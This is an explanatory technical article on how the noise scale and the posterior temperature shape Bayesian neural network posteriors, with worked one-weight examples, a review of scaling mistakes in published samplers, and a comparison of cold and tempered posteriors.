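# Noise scale and posterior temperature in Bayesian neural networks

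## What a Bayesian neural network computes

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its weights, whereas ordinary training keeps one value for each weight. The network predicts by averaging over many plausible settings of the weights, and the spread of their predictions gives a measure of its uncertainty. Two numbers strongly affect the distribution. The noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the random error that the model assumes in each observation. The temperature T sharpens or flattens the whole distribution. Both are usually set in a configuration file alongside the step size and the number of iterations, but unlike those settings, they help define the distribution itself.

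### Weights, energy and posterior

A neural network is a function f(x, w) of an input x and all the network's weights w. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. Given n training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), ordinary training searches for one w that makes each f(xᵢ, w) close to yᵢ. Bayesian inference adds a likelihood and a prior.

The likelihood p(y | x, w) is the probability of observing y if the weights are w. In regression, where y is a number, the usual assumption is that y equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. For one observation this gives

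−log p(y | x, w) = (y − f(x, w))² / (2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

which is the familiar squared error, divided by 2σ², plus a term that does not involve the weights. In classification the network returns one number zₖ per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The negative log of the probability given to the correct class is the cross-entropy loss. It contains no σ.

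The prior p(w) describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. Most people use an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean zero and variance s². In *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) attribute the Gaussian's popularity to its well-studied mathematics, and see no theoretical evidence that it is better than other priors.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of all the data. It is easier to work with the negative log of that product, the energy:

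U(w) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − log p(w)

The posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in, is then

p(w | data) = exp(−U(w)) / Z

where Z, the evidence, is the integral of exp(−U) over all possible weights. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior the energy is

U(w) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² + (1/2s²) Σⱼ wⱼ² + constant

The word "energy" comes from statistical physics, where a system at temperature T occupies a state of energy E with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, treats the Bayesian posterior as the case T = 1. Lowering the energy of the weights by 1 then multiplies their posterior density by about 2.7.

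The single w with the lowest energy is what one gets from ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Using it alone throws away the rest of the posterior. A Bayesian prediction for a new input x′ keeps it, and averages:

p(y′ | x′, data) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | data) dw ≈ (1/M) Σₘ p(y′ | x′, wₘ)

This is the predictive distribution. The approximation on the right uses M sets of weights w₁, w₂, … drawn from the posterior.

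### Two kinds of uncertainty

The predictive distribution can be wide because of aleatoric uncertainty, which more data does not remove, or epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the function itself and shrinks with more data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with repeated ruler measurements of a table. The readings differ slightly because the eye and the markings never line up in quite the same way, and a thousand earlier readings do not make the next one less noisy. An example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on 100 pictures of dogs and one picture of a cat. It fails on many cats, and training it on more pictures of cats fixes this.

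In regression with Gaussian noise the two simply add. At a given input,

predictive variance = σ² + variance of f(x′, w) over the posterior

Suppose three sampled networks predict 2.0, 2.4 and 2.8, and σ is 0.3. The variance of the three predictions is about 0.107 and the noise variance is 0.09, so the total variance is about 0.197, a standard deviation of 0.44. The 0.107 comes from the inference, while the 0.09 is the square of a number chosen in advance. If σ is a fixed setting, more data will not correct it.

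The usual way to split uncertainty in classification uses entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally probable and zero when one class has probability 1. The entropy of the averaged probabilities measures total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual networks' probabilities measures the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. With two classes, if one sampled network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.99 and another assigns it 0.01, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 0.69 (in natural units), of which about 0.64 is epistemic. If both networks assign 0.5, the total is still 0.69, but all of it is aleatoric.

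### How inference methods use the energy

Nobody can compute Z for a network of realistic size, since it is an integral over all the weights at once. Practical methods don't need Z because they use only differences in U or its gradient, and the constant log Z drops out of both.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods generate a chain of weight settings that, in the long run, visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. The simplest version proposes a small random change to the weights, compares the posterior density before and after, and accepts or rejects the change by a random rule that favours higher density. *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (Chandra and Simmons, 2023) builds up this version in code.

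Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes much longer moves. It treats the weights as the position of a frictionless puck on a surface whose height is U, gives the puck a random momentum, and follows its motion in small steps using the gradient of U. At the end it accepts the new position with probability min(1, exp(−ΔH)), where H is U plus the kinetic energy and ΔH is its change along the path. Perfect simulation would keep H constant, so the accept step only corrects the simulation's numerical error. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on 512 of Google's TPU chips for a 20-layer image classifier, and report that one sample can take tens of thousands of passes over the training data.

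Langevin dynamics takes one gradient step at a time and adds random noise:

w ← w − δ ∇U(w) + √(2δ) ξ

Here δ is the step size and ξ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, which keeps the weights from settling at the minimum. *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Welling and Teh, 2011) replaces the full gradient with an estimate from a small batch of data and drops the accept step. They argue that the added noise has variance 2δ, while the batch error contributes variance proportional to δ², so the batch error becomes negligible relative to the noise as δ shrinks. The discretisation error also shrinks, so there is less need to reject proposals. Samplers of this family are called stochastic-gradient MCMC.

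In practice people often hold δ constant, which makes the sampled posterior slightly wrong. For a single weight with energy aw²/2, the true posterior variance is 1/a, but even with exact gradients the Langevin update settles at a variance of (1/a) / (1 − δa/2). This is 11% too large when δa = 0.2 and 5% too large when δa = 0.1. Batch noise increases the variance further. The analysis in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) also shows that constant-step Langevin sampling generally overestimates the posterior covariance. A decreasing step removes the bias but makes the chain move ever more slowly, as Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*. *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2026) proves bounds on the bias, but only for strongly convex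 energies, which are bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Neural network energies have many minima, so those bounds do not carry over directly.

Mean-field variational inference gives up on sampling the posterior. It picks a Gaussian q with an independent mean and variance for each weight and adjusts these to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which one can write as

ELBO(q) = −(average of U(w) when w comes from q) + entropy of q

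The first term favours low energy and the second favours a wide q. Maximising their sum brings q as close to the posterior as its form allows, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Because q cannot represent dependence between weights, Arbel and colleagues expect it to understate the overall uncertainty. A benchmark in *probly* (2026) still uses this method, fitting such a Gaussian to an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It sets the prior standard deviation to 0.5 and the initial standard deviation of q to 0.01, and predicts with 100 weight samples.

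The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred at a minimum w₀ of U, which is found by training the network. The covariance is A⁻¹, where A is the matrix of second derivatives of U at w₀, so the Gaussian is narrow in directions where U rises steeply. It covers only the region around that one minimum, and for large networks A itself needs approximating.

### Scoring the predictions

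Squared error compares the predicted mean with the observed value and ignores the predicted spread. That makes it a poor judge of a method whose purpose is to estimate spread. The standard alternative is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out data, the average of −log p(y′ | x′, data) over points that the network did not train on. Lower is better. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and variance v, the NLL of one point is

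½ log(2πv) + (y′ − μ)² / (2v)

When a Gaussian prediction misses by 1, its negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 1.42 if the predicted standard deviation is 1, 3.23 if it is 10, and 48.6 if it is 0.1. The squared error is 1 in all three cases, but NLL penalizes the vague prediction modestly and the overconfident one heavily. NLL is also a proper scoring rule, so on average no prediction scores better than the true distribution.

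Calibration is a separate check of whether stated confidence matches observed frequency. About 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence should be right, and in regression about 90% of observed values should fall inside the 90% intervals. For classifiers, the expected calibration error sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. A low error does not guarantee that the confidence is useful. Valdenegro-Toro describes a classifier that gives every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. This classifier is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

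### What a longer run can and cannot fix

The target distribution is the distribution over weights that a sampler would reach if run forever without numerical error, or that another method approximates. Its density is proportional to exp(−U(w)/T), where U includes the noise scale and the prior variance. Both of these and the temperature T are set before any sampler runs.

The step size and the number of steps in HMC do not change the posterior being sampled, but a bad choice wastes computation. Neal calls them "parameters of the algorithm" and proves that the HMC update leaves the target distribution unchanged whatever their values. In the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, raising the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0005 cut the average acceptance probability from 72.2% to 12.5%, so with the accept step in place, most proposals at the larger step size would be rejected.

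*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of Langevin dynamics with momentum, in which friction γ slows the motion and random kicks of strength √(2γT) keep it going. Raising γ increases both the damping and the kicks. These effects cancel in the long run, so γ changes only how fast the chain reaches its long-run distribution. Raising the temperature T strengthens only the kicks, so the chain settles into a wider distribution.

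In constant-step Langevin sampling, the step size δ affects the distribution the chain converges to, but this is an error relative to the target posterior, and it vanishes as δ goes to zero. Changing σ changes the target posterior itself. In the *probly* benchmark, the 100 weight samples and the initial standard deviation of 0.01 are settings of the algorithm, while the prior standard deviation of 0.5 is part of the target.

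Suppose a thermometer's readings scatter by 1 degree and the model assumes σ = 0.1. HMC will sample the posterior that would be right for a thermometer ten times as precise, and running it longer will only yield more samples from that same posterior. The usual convergence checks will not catch the mistake. One of them, R̂, compares the variation between separate chains with the variation within each, and a value near 1 suggests that the chains agree. Every chain uses the same σ, so R̂ can be near 1 even when σ is wrong.

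Held-out NLL can reveal this problem. If the sampled networks nearly coincide, the predicted standard deviation is about 0.1, and a typical error of 1 degree gives an NLL of 48.6 instead of 1.42. But a bad NLL could also come from a chain that was too short, and a good one doesn't prove that the sampler worked. Izmailov and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results do not imply an accurate approximation of the posterior average. So it makes sense to check the sampler at a fixed σ, s² and T before comparing different values of them.

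## How the noise scale enters the posterior

In a regression network, the noise scale σ determines how much each observation counts relative to the prior. The smaller σ is, the more strongly a given prediction error counts as evidence against the weights that produced it. At prediction time, σ also adds spread. People who train networks by least squares can ignore these effects, because least squares needs no value for σ.

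### The energy and its minimum

Write S(w) for the sum of squared residuals and ‖w‖² for the sum of squared weights. The energy for Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior is then

U(w) = S(w)/(2σ²) + ‖w‖²/(2s²) + constant

The constant includes the term (n/2) log(2πσ²), which has no effect while σ stays fixed. It matters when training also learns σ, since S(w)/(2σ²) alone keeps falling as σ grows. *Multi-Objective Optimization Under Uncertainty of Part Quality in Fused Filament Fabrication* (2026), which applies a Bayesian network to 3D printing, keeps the log term in its loss to prevent the network from predicting infinite uncertainty.

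Multiplying the energy by 2σ² gives

2σ² U(w) = S(w) + λ‖w‖² + constant, with λ = σ²/s²

Multiplying the negative log posterior by a positive constant does not move its minimum, so the posterior mode depends on σ and s only through the ratio λ = σ²/s². This λ is the weight-decay strength in code that adds λ‖w‖² to a summed squared error, so you can tune weight decay, and therefore the ratio, and never specify σ. Without weight decay, the ratio drops out too. For fixed σ, the negative log likelihood is a constant plus a positive multiple of the mean squared error, as *Discovering uncertainty* (2025) shows, so minimising one minimises the other.

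The width of the posterior depends on the sizes of σ² and s² as well as their ratio. Multiplying both by four leaves λ and the locations of the minima of U unchanged, but it shrinks the difference in U between any two settings of the weights to a quarter, so the posterior spreads out. For a model that is linear in its weights, the posterior standard deviations exactly double.

Networks are not linear in their weights, but near a minimum a linear approximation shows which directions σ affects. Take a direction in weight space and let h be the sum, over the data points, of the squared change in output per unit of movement in that direction. With suitably chosen axes, the posterior variance along each one is

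1 / (h/σ² + 1/s²)

In directions where h is large, the posterior standard deviation is close to σ/√h, so halving σ roughly halves it. In directions where h is zero, it equals the prior standard deviation s, whatever σ is. A network with a million weights, one output and 1,000 data points has at least 999,000 directions where h is zero.

### One weight, worked through

Take the model y = wx plus noise, with a single weight w and the prior N(0, 1), so that s = 1. There are 100 observations. Their squared inputs sum to 20, and the products xᵢyᵢ also sum to 20, which makes the least-squares value 20/20 = 1. The sum of squared residuals is then S(1) + 20(w − 1)², and the energy is

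U(w) = 10(w − 1)²/σ² + w²/2 + constant

This is a quadratic in w, so the posterior is exactly Gaussian. Setting the derivative to zero gives its mean, and the reciprocal of the second derivative gives its variance:

mean = 20/(20 + σ²), variance = 1/(20/σ² + 1)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the least-squares value, 1, with weight 20/σ², and the prior mean, 0, with weight 1. The last two columns below give the standard deviation of a predicted observation, √(σ² + x² × posterior variance), at x = 1 and x = 10.

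| σ | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Predicted spread at x = 1 | Predicted spread at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9995 | 0.022 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.218 | 1.02 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.913 | 10.0 | 13.5 |

All three rows use the same 100 observations. At σ = 0.1 the data outweigh the prior by 2,000 to 1, and the posterior is tightly concentrated around the least-squares value. At σ = 10 the data have a weight of 0.2 against the prior's 1, and the posterior is close to N(0, 1). The two weights are equal at σ = √20, about 4.5, where the mean is exactly 0.5.

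Scaling σ and s by the same factor changes the width of the posterior but not its mean. If both are 0.1, both 1 or both 10, then λ = 1 and the posterior mean is 0.952, but the standard deviations are 0.022, 0.218 and 2.18 respectively. Ordinary training with weight decay gives the same answer in all three cases, even though the posterior is a hundred times wider in the last than in the first.

### The two jobs of σ

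σ's first job is to weight the data during inference. A residual of 1 adds 0.5 to the energy when σ is 1, 50 when σ is 0.1, and 0.005 when σ is 10. The second job comes afterwards, when the model predicts new observations. Koermer and Klein (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, describe the typical procedure: draw a set of weights from the approximate posterior, then draw an observation from the Gaussian likelihood with those weights and the same fixed σ².

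It is easy to skip the second step and plot only the spread of the sampled functions, which gives a band for the function, not for the observations. In the one-weight example with σ = 1, the 95% band for the function at x = 1 is 0.952 ± 0.43, but under the same model only about a third of new observations there would fall inside it. The band correctly describes the epistemic uncertainty, but it looks badly overconfident when checked against held-out observations.

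The noise variance σ² affects both the width of the posterior over the weights and the spread of the predictions, so changing it to correct one can distort the other. Suppose the posterior seems too wide and someone lowers σ² from 1 to 0.2 to narrow it. The posterior standard deviation falls from 0.218 to 0.0995, and the predictive standard deviation at x = 1 falls from 1.02 to 0.46. If the real noise has a standard deviation of 1, those predictions are far too confident. Counting each observation five times while keeping σ = 1 gives exactly the same posterior over w, since 5 × 20 equals 20/0.2. But the predictive standard deviation at x = 1 is then 1.005, because the predictions still include noise with a standard deviation of 1.

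Classification has no noise scale σ. The softmax probabilities describe the randomness in the labels, so for a given prior, the main remaining way to change how strongly the data influence the posterior is to change how many times each observation counts.

People choose σ in regression in different ways. Bayes by Backprop, a well-known form of mean-field variational inference, fixes it in advance by cross-validation, according to *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (Monemi, Amini and colleagues, 2026). That paper instead gives the variance its own posterior. Both approaches make σ a visible part of the model, though in other work it often isn't.

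### Setting σ by accident

Code for a Bayesian neural network usually starts from a loss function written for ordinary training. When a sampler treats any squared-error loss as an energy, the loss implies a value of σ, which can be found by setting the loss equal to S(w)/(2σ²), where S(w) is the sum of squared errors.

If the energy contains the plain sum of squared errors, then 1/(2σ²) = 1, so σ² = 1/2 and σ is about 0.71. If it contains half the sum, σ = 1. Either value can be plausible for standardised targets, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. But σ = 0.71 makes the noise variance half of the target variance, which is far too much for a data set where a good network explains 99% of the variance.

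Averaging the squared errors is much worse, because it sets 1/(2σ²) = 1/n, so σ² = n/2. With 1,000 standardised targets, the implied σ is about 22, although the total standard deviation of the data is 1. A network that predicts zero everywhere has a mean squared error of 1, and a perfect network has 0, so their energies differ by 1. At equal prior density, the perfect network therefore has only 2.7 times the posterior density of the other. With σ = 0.3, the energy gap would be more than 5,500.

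The posterior therefore stays close to the prior. For example, with one standardised input, a least-squares slope of 0.9 and a N(0, 1) prior on the slope, the averaged loss gives a posterior mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Using the data's residual variance of 0.19 as the noise variance would give a standard deviation of 0.014.

Mistakes with units cause the same problem but are harder to notice. A default of σ = 0.1 is reasonable for many standardised targets. For house prices with a standard deviation of $200,000, it corresponds to noise of $20,000 if the prices are standardised, but only ten cents if someone forgets to standardise them.

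Minibatch training can also introduce an error in the strength of the prior. The full energy has n likelihood terms and one prior term. Wenzel and colleagues estimate its gradient by averaging the likelihood gradient over the batch, adding the prior's gradient divided by n, and multiplying the sum by n. Code that divides the prior's gradient by the batch size instead of n makes the prior too strong by a factor of n divided by the batch size. For 50,000 images and batches of 128, that factor is about 390, which reduces the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior from 1 to about 0.05.

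*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) gives a minibatch formula with the mistake just described, in which the factor n over batch size multiplies the log prior as well as the likelihood. *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) prints the factor upside down, as batch size over n. With the same 50,000 images and batches of 128, that formula as printed would give the whole training set about as much weight as a third of one image. These are probably misprints, and the code behind the experiments may well be right.

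A Langevin sampler also depends on the noise it injects. To keep the numbers at a convenient size, the code may use the gradient of U/n. With learning rate ℓ, the injected noise then needs variance 2ℓ/n. If the variance is c times that, the sampler converges to a density proportional to exp(−U/c), up to discretisation error. In regression, this is the posterior for an observation noise variance of cσ² and a prior variance of cs². Omitting the division by n in the injected noise variance makes c equal to n.

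Some software makes this scaling explicit. Normal Computing's *Constructing Log Posteriors*, a guide to the PyTorch library *posteriors*, tells users to average the log posterior over the batch and then set the library's temperature, which divides the log density, to one over the number of data points, n. This keeps settings such as the learning rate consistent across batch sizes. But the library's Langevin sampler has a default temperature of 1.0, according to its reference page, Normal Computing's *SGLD*. A user who averages the log posterior but leaves the temperature at its default gets a posterior that is too flat, with its log density divided by n.

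The one-weight example can be used to test for such mistakes because its exact answer is known. The table shows how several of them affect the result when n = 100 and the intended values of σ and s are both 1.

| What the code does | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct energy | 0.952 | 0.218 |
| Sums squared errors without the factor ½ | 0.976 | 0.156 |
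| Averages squared errors, keeps the prior in full | 0.286 | 0.845 |
| Divides the whole energy by n | 0.952 | 2.18 |
| Counts every observation five times | 0.990 | 0.0995 |
| Divides the prior by a batch size of 10, not by n | 0.667 | 0.183 |
| Injects noise with 1/√n of the right variance | 0.952 | 0.069 |

Three of the seven rows have a mean of 0.952, but only one of them is correct. Someone who checked only the fitted line would accept all three, even though the widest of their posteriors is more than thirty times as wide as the narrowest.

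### Reweighted data in published experiments

Several well-known papers on sampling neural network posteriors used a reweighted target, sometimes unintentionally. Wenzel and colleagues reviewed the literature and identified the reweighting factors.

One of these factors comes from a sampler. *Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced a Langevin sampler that adapts its step size to each weight. Wenzel and colleagues found that it sampled with the energy multiplied by √n, which they attributed to an implementation mistake. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the multiplier is about 224. This has the same effect as counting every image 224 times and raising the prior to the power 224. In a regression problem of that size, σ and s would both be about 15 times smaller than the values in the paper.

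Zhang and colleagues then adopted the factor. They describe the sampling stage of their method as T = 1, the ordinary posterior, but their main network experiments used Li and colleagues' temperature of about 0.0045 without tuning it. They call this a practical technique for fast convergence in limited time, while Wenzel and colleagues describe it less favorably. In a later revision they tried a range of temperatures, and the lowest held-out NLL came at 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.01 on CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, so 0.0045 was not the best value for their own sampler.

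*Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification* (Heek and Kalchbrenner, 2019) defines the energy as the negative log of the joint density of data and weights. Wenzel and colleagues wrote to Heek and Kalchbrenner and learned that their code had counted the data five times, which the paper does not mention. The justification was data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies of each image. The sampler beat a tuned optimiser on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, with 77.5% accuracy against 76.2% and an NLL of 0.883 against 0.947. Because the data were counted five times, these results are not evidence about the ordinary posterior.

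Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, did the same thing openly in variational inference. They noticed that augmentation gave slightly worse results than they expected and affected calibration, so they multiplied the data count in the objective. The factor was 10 on CIFAR-10, for five crops (four corners and the centre) and their mirror images, and 5 on ImageNet. They found that the precise value mattered little once they had retuned the prior slightly.

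They also explain why ordinary training gives no guidance here. With an averaged loss plus a weight penalty, multiplying the penalty by a constant and dividing the data count by the same constant leaves the minimum unchanged. In the Bayesian objective, the two quantities are separate. The same ambiguity exists between σ² and s² in regression, with the data count in place of 1/σ².

Is it right to count augmented copies as new data? Bachmann and colleagues work out a case simple enough to solve exactly. The task is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance σ² from samples, each replaced by B noisy copies. The copies share the original sample's error, so they are correlated. If the extra noise has variance v, then treating the copies as independent overstates the evidence by a factor of

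(v + Bσ²) / (v + σ²)

When the copies are almost identical, v is close to 0 and the factor is close to B, so five copies carry about as much information as one observation. When v = σ² and there are five copies, the factor is 3. Dividing the log likelihood by this factor recovers the exact posterior. Images differ because a network can learn from a flipped photograph of an otter that flipping does not matter, which it could not learn from the original alone. A network that already treats the two alike gains almost nothing from the second copy, and a factor of 5 or 10 is hard to defend for such a network.

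The usual training loop shows the network one random version of each image per pass and still divides by the original n, so it does not multiply the data. If there are K possible versions, each one counts on average for 1/K of an observation. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) concludes that this kind of augmentation softens the likelihood and makes the fit more diffuse. In its image experiments, adding augmentation worsened the fit to the original training images across a wide range of temperatures. Augmentation can therefore overcount or undercount the data, depending on whether the code sums or averages the copies' log likelihoods and on how much the network's predictions vary across copies.

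## Likelihood tempering, cold posteriors and the noise scale

A temperature can describe all the reweightings above. Counting the data five times, as Heek and Kalchbrenner's code did, raises the likelihood to the power 5 and leaves the prior unchanged. Multiplying the whole energy by √n, as Li and colleagues' sampler did, raises both the likelihood and the prior to the power √n. The two operations therefore have different target distributions.

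### Two ways to apply a temperature

A tempered likelihood has the exponent 1/T on the likelihood alone. It gives the tempered posterior:

p_tempered(w) ∝ p(data | w)^(1/T) × p(w)

A cold posterior has the exponent on both factors:

p_cold(w) ∝ [p(data | w) × p(w)]^(1/T) = exp(−U(w)/T)

The tempered and cold posteriors both equal the ordinary posterior at T = 1. At T = 0.2, the tempered posterior raises only the likelihood to the fifth power, while the cold posterior raises the prior to the fifth power as well. The name "cold posterior" comes from Wenzel and colleagues and applies when T is below 1. Some papers swap the two names, so checking the formula is safer.

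*On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* describes how a Langevin sampler can target either the cold or the tempered posterior. For the cold posterior, the sampler follows the gradient of the ordinary energy and injects noise at temperature T. For the tempered posterior, it keeps the noise at temperature 1 and multiplies only the log-likelihood gradient by 1/T. Equivalently, it can multiply the log-prior gradient by T and inject noise at temperature T. Lowering only the noise temperature therefore tightens the prior as well.

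### Gaussian noise: temperature as a change of variance

With Gaussian noise of fixed σ and a Gaussian prior, the negative log densities are, up to constants,

tempered: S(w)/(2Tσ²) + ‖w‖²/(2s²)

cold: S(w)/(2Tσ²) + ‖w‖²/(2Ts²)

The tempered energy is the ordinary energy with Tσ² in place of σ². *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (Zhang and Randrianarisoa, 2026) states, for a linear network, that the tempered posterior is the exact posterior of the same model with noise variance Tσ². The algebra doesn't depend on the network's architecture. For example, T = 0.25 with σ = 1 gives the same distribution over weights as σ = 0.5 without tempering. The identity requires a fixed σ, because when the model learns σ, the temperature also scales the log σ² term.

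The cold version replaces σ² with Tσ² and s² with Ts². The ratio λ = σ²/s² stays the same, so cooling doesn't move the minima of the energy and only narrows the distribution around them.

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, shows that a tempered posterior at temperature T with prior variance s² is the same as a cold posterior at that temperature with prior variance s²/T. Tuning the prior variance freely at each temperature will therefore give the same best result for both, but fixing it at 1 may not.

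The conversion depends on the shape of the prior. A Gaussian raised to a power above 1 is a narrower Gaussian, but a Student-t prior, which allows occasional very large weights, changes shape. With 3 degrees of freedom and T = 0.1, raising it to the tenth power gives a Student-t with 39 degrees of freedom, which is almost Gaussian. Unlike tempering only the likelihood, cooling the full posterior therefore removes most of the heavy tail that motivated the choice of prior.

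In the one-weight example from the previous section, with σ = 1 and s = 1, the energy is 10(w − 1)² + w²/2. Tempering multiplies only the first term by 1/T, while cooling multiplies both terms by 1/T.

| T | Tempered mean | Tempered standard deviation | Cold (or warm) mean | Cold (or warm) standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.952 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.218 | 0.952 | 0.218 |
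| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.071 | 0.952 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 0.9995 | 0.0224 | 0.952 | 0.0218 |

At T = 0.01 the tempered posterior is the same as the ordinary posterior for σ = 0.1. The cold posterior is almost equally narrow, but its mean is 0.047 lower, about two of its standard deviations, because the prior still pulls it toward zero as strongly as at T = 1.

The gap is larger in the many directions of weight space that the data do not constrain. Tempering the likelihood leaves the posterior variance there at s², while cooling multiplies it by T. With s = 1 and T = 0.01, the standard deviation in an unconstrained direction is 1 under the tempered posterior and 0.1 under the cold one. If the prediction for a new input depends on such a direction, the predictive distribution is wide under the tempered posterior and narrow under the cold one, even though no observation supports the narrower distribution.

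Cooling the whole posterior can still be better than tempering only the likelihood when the mean is already right. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, study linear regression with a known prior and known noise. They prove that when mean-field inference targets the cold posterior, the fitted Gaussian keeps the same mean at every T and its covariance is multiplied by T. This suits their aim of correcting only the variance, because the mean is already exact and tempering the likelihood would move it. For the commonly suspected causes of the cold posterior effect, such as a wrong prior or likelihood, they recommend tempering the likelihood instead.

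### Which noise to use for predictions

A temperature T changes the distribution over weights but does not determine how much noise to add when predicting a new observation. Both σ² and Tσ² are natural choices for the noise variance, and they can give very different predictions.

In the one-weight example, the tempered posterior at T = 0.01 gives the function a variance of 0.0005 at x = 1. The predictive standard deviation is therefore 1.000 with the original noise variance and 0.102 with the rescaled one. The table shows the expected NLL of a new observation, assuming the true weight is 1.

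| True noise standard deviation | Predict with σ² = 1 | Predict with Tσ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 46.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | −0.88 |

Predicting with variance Tσ², where T < 1, amounts to assuming that the noise scale is smaller than σ. The procedure is then ordinary Bayesian inference with a different σ, so tuning T on held-out data means tuning the noise scale.

Predicting with σ² is the same as counting each observation 100 times and leaving the noise variance unchanged, like the fivefold count in the previous section. No single value of σ reproduces this combination. Predicting with σ² can make sense when the reason for the temperature is unrelated to noise. For example, Odgers and colleagues use T to correct an approximation in a model whose σ they know to be right, so they keep σ² in their predictions. Under this convention the predicted variance never falls below σ², however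 low T is.

A plot of NLL against T therefore depends on whether the predictive noise variance is Tσ² or σ². If σ is ten times too large, lowering T can reduce the NLL substantially with Tσ² but hardly at all with σ².

### Gaussian processes

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, derive the exact effect of cooling in Gaussian-process regression. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel function. Gaussian processes are relevant here because the prior over functions of many neural networks approaches one as the layers become infinitely wide.

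Let K be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, k the vector of kernel values between a new input and the training inputs, and κ the kernel value of the new input with itself. The prediction for a new observation has

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = κ − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k + σ²

Multiplying the kernel and the noise variance by T leaves the mean unchanged, because the factor T from k cancels the factor 1/T from the inverse matrix. It also multiplies the variance by T, because every term keeps one factor of T. The resulting mean and variance are exactly the cold posterior's prediction if the noise is cooled too. Adlam and colleagues conclude that a cold posterior in this setting is an ordinary posterior with a rescaled kernel and rescaled noise. Tuning T on validation data is then a form of empirical Bayes, which means choosing the prior's settings from data.

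They tested this on synthetic data, with 100 inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian, a true function drawn from a Gaussian process with a smooth kernel, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. They then ran inference with the correct kernel and three assumed noise scales. NLL was lowest at T = 1 when the assumed scale was the correct 0.1, at T below 1 when it was 1, and at T above 1 when it was 0.01. A wrong noise scale alone can therefore produce a cold or a warm optimum, even when the inference is exact and the prior is right.

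Because the mean never moves, cooling cannot improve the squared error in this model. It can only rescale the predicted variance. The best T on held-out data has a simple formula. If eᵢ is the error on point i and vᵢ the predicted variance at T = 1, the NLL as a function of T is the average of ½ log(2πTvᵢ) + eᵢ²/(2Tvᵢ). Setting its derivative to zero gives

T = average of eᵢ²/vᵢ

This is below 1 when the errors are smaller than the model predicted and above 1 when they are larger.

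Cooling only partly corrects a wrong σ, as the one-weight model shows. Suppose σ is set to 1 when its true value is 0.1 and the true weight is 1. At x = 1 the formula gives T = 0.0117, which lowers the expected NLL from 0.95 to −0.78. Correcting σ to 0.1 lowers it to −0.88. The gap remains because the posterior mean stays at 0.952 at every T, since the ratio of noise variance to prior variance is still wrong. Tempering only the likelihood at T = 0.01, with Tσ² as the predictive noise variance, recovers the correct model exactly.

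### Why softmax is different

The Tσ² identity holds because a Gaussian density raised to a power is another Gaussian density times a constant that does not depend on the weights, so the constant drops out of the posterior. Raising a softmax probability to a power gives another softmax probability times a factor that does depend on the weights, and that factor stays in the posterior.

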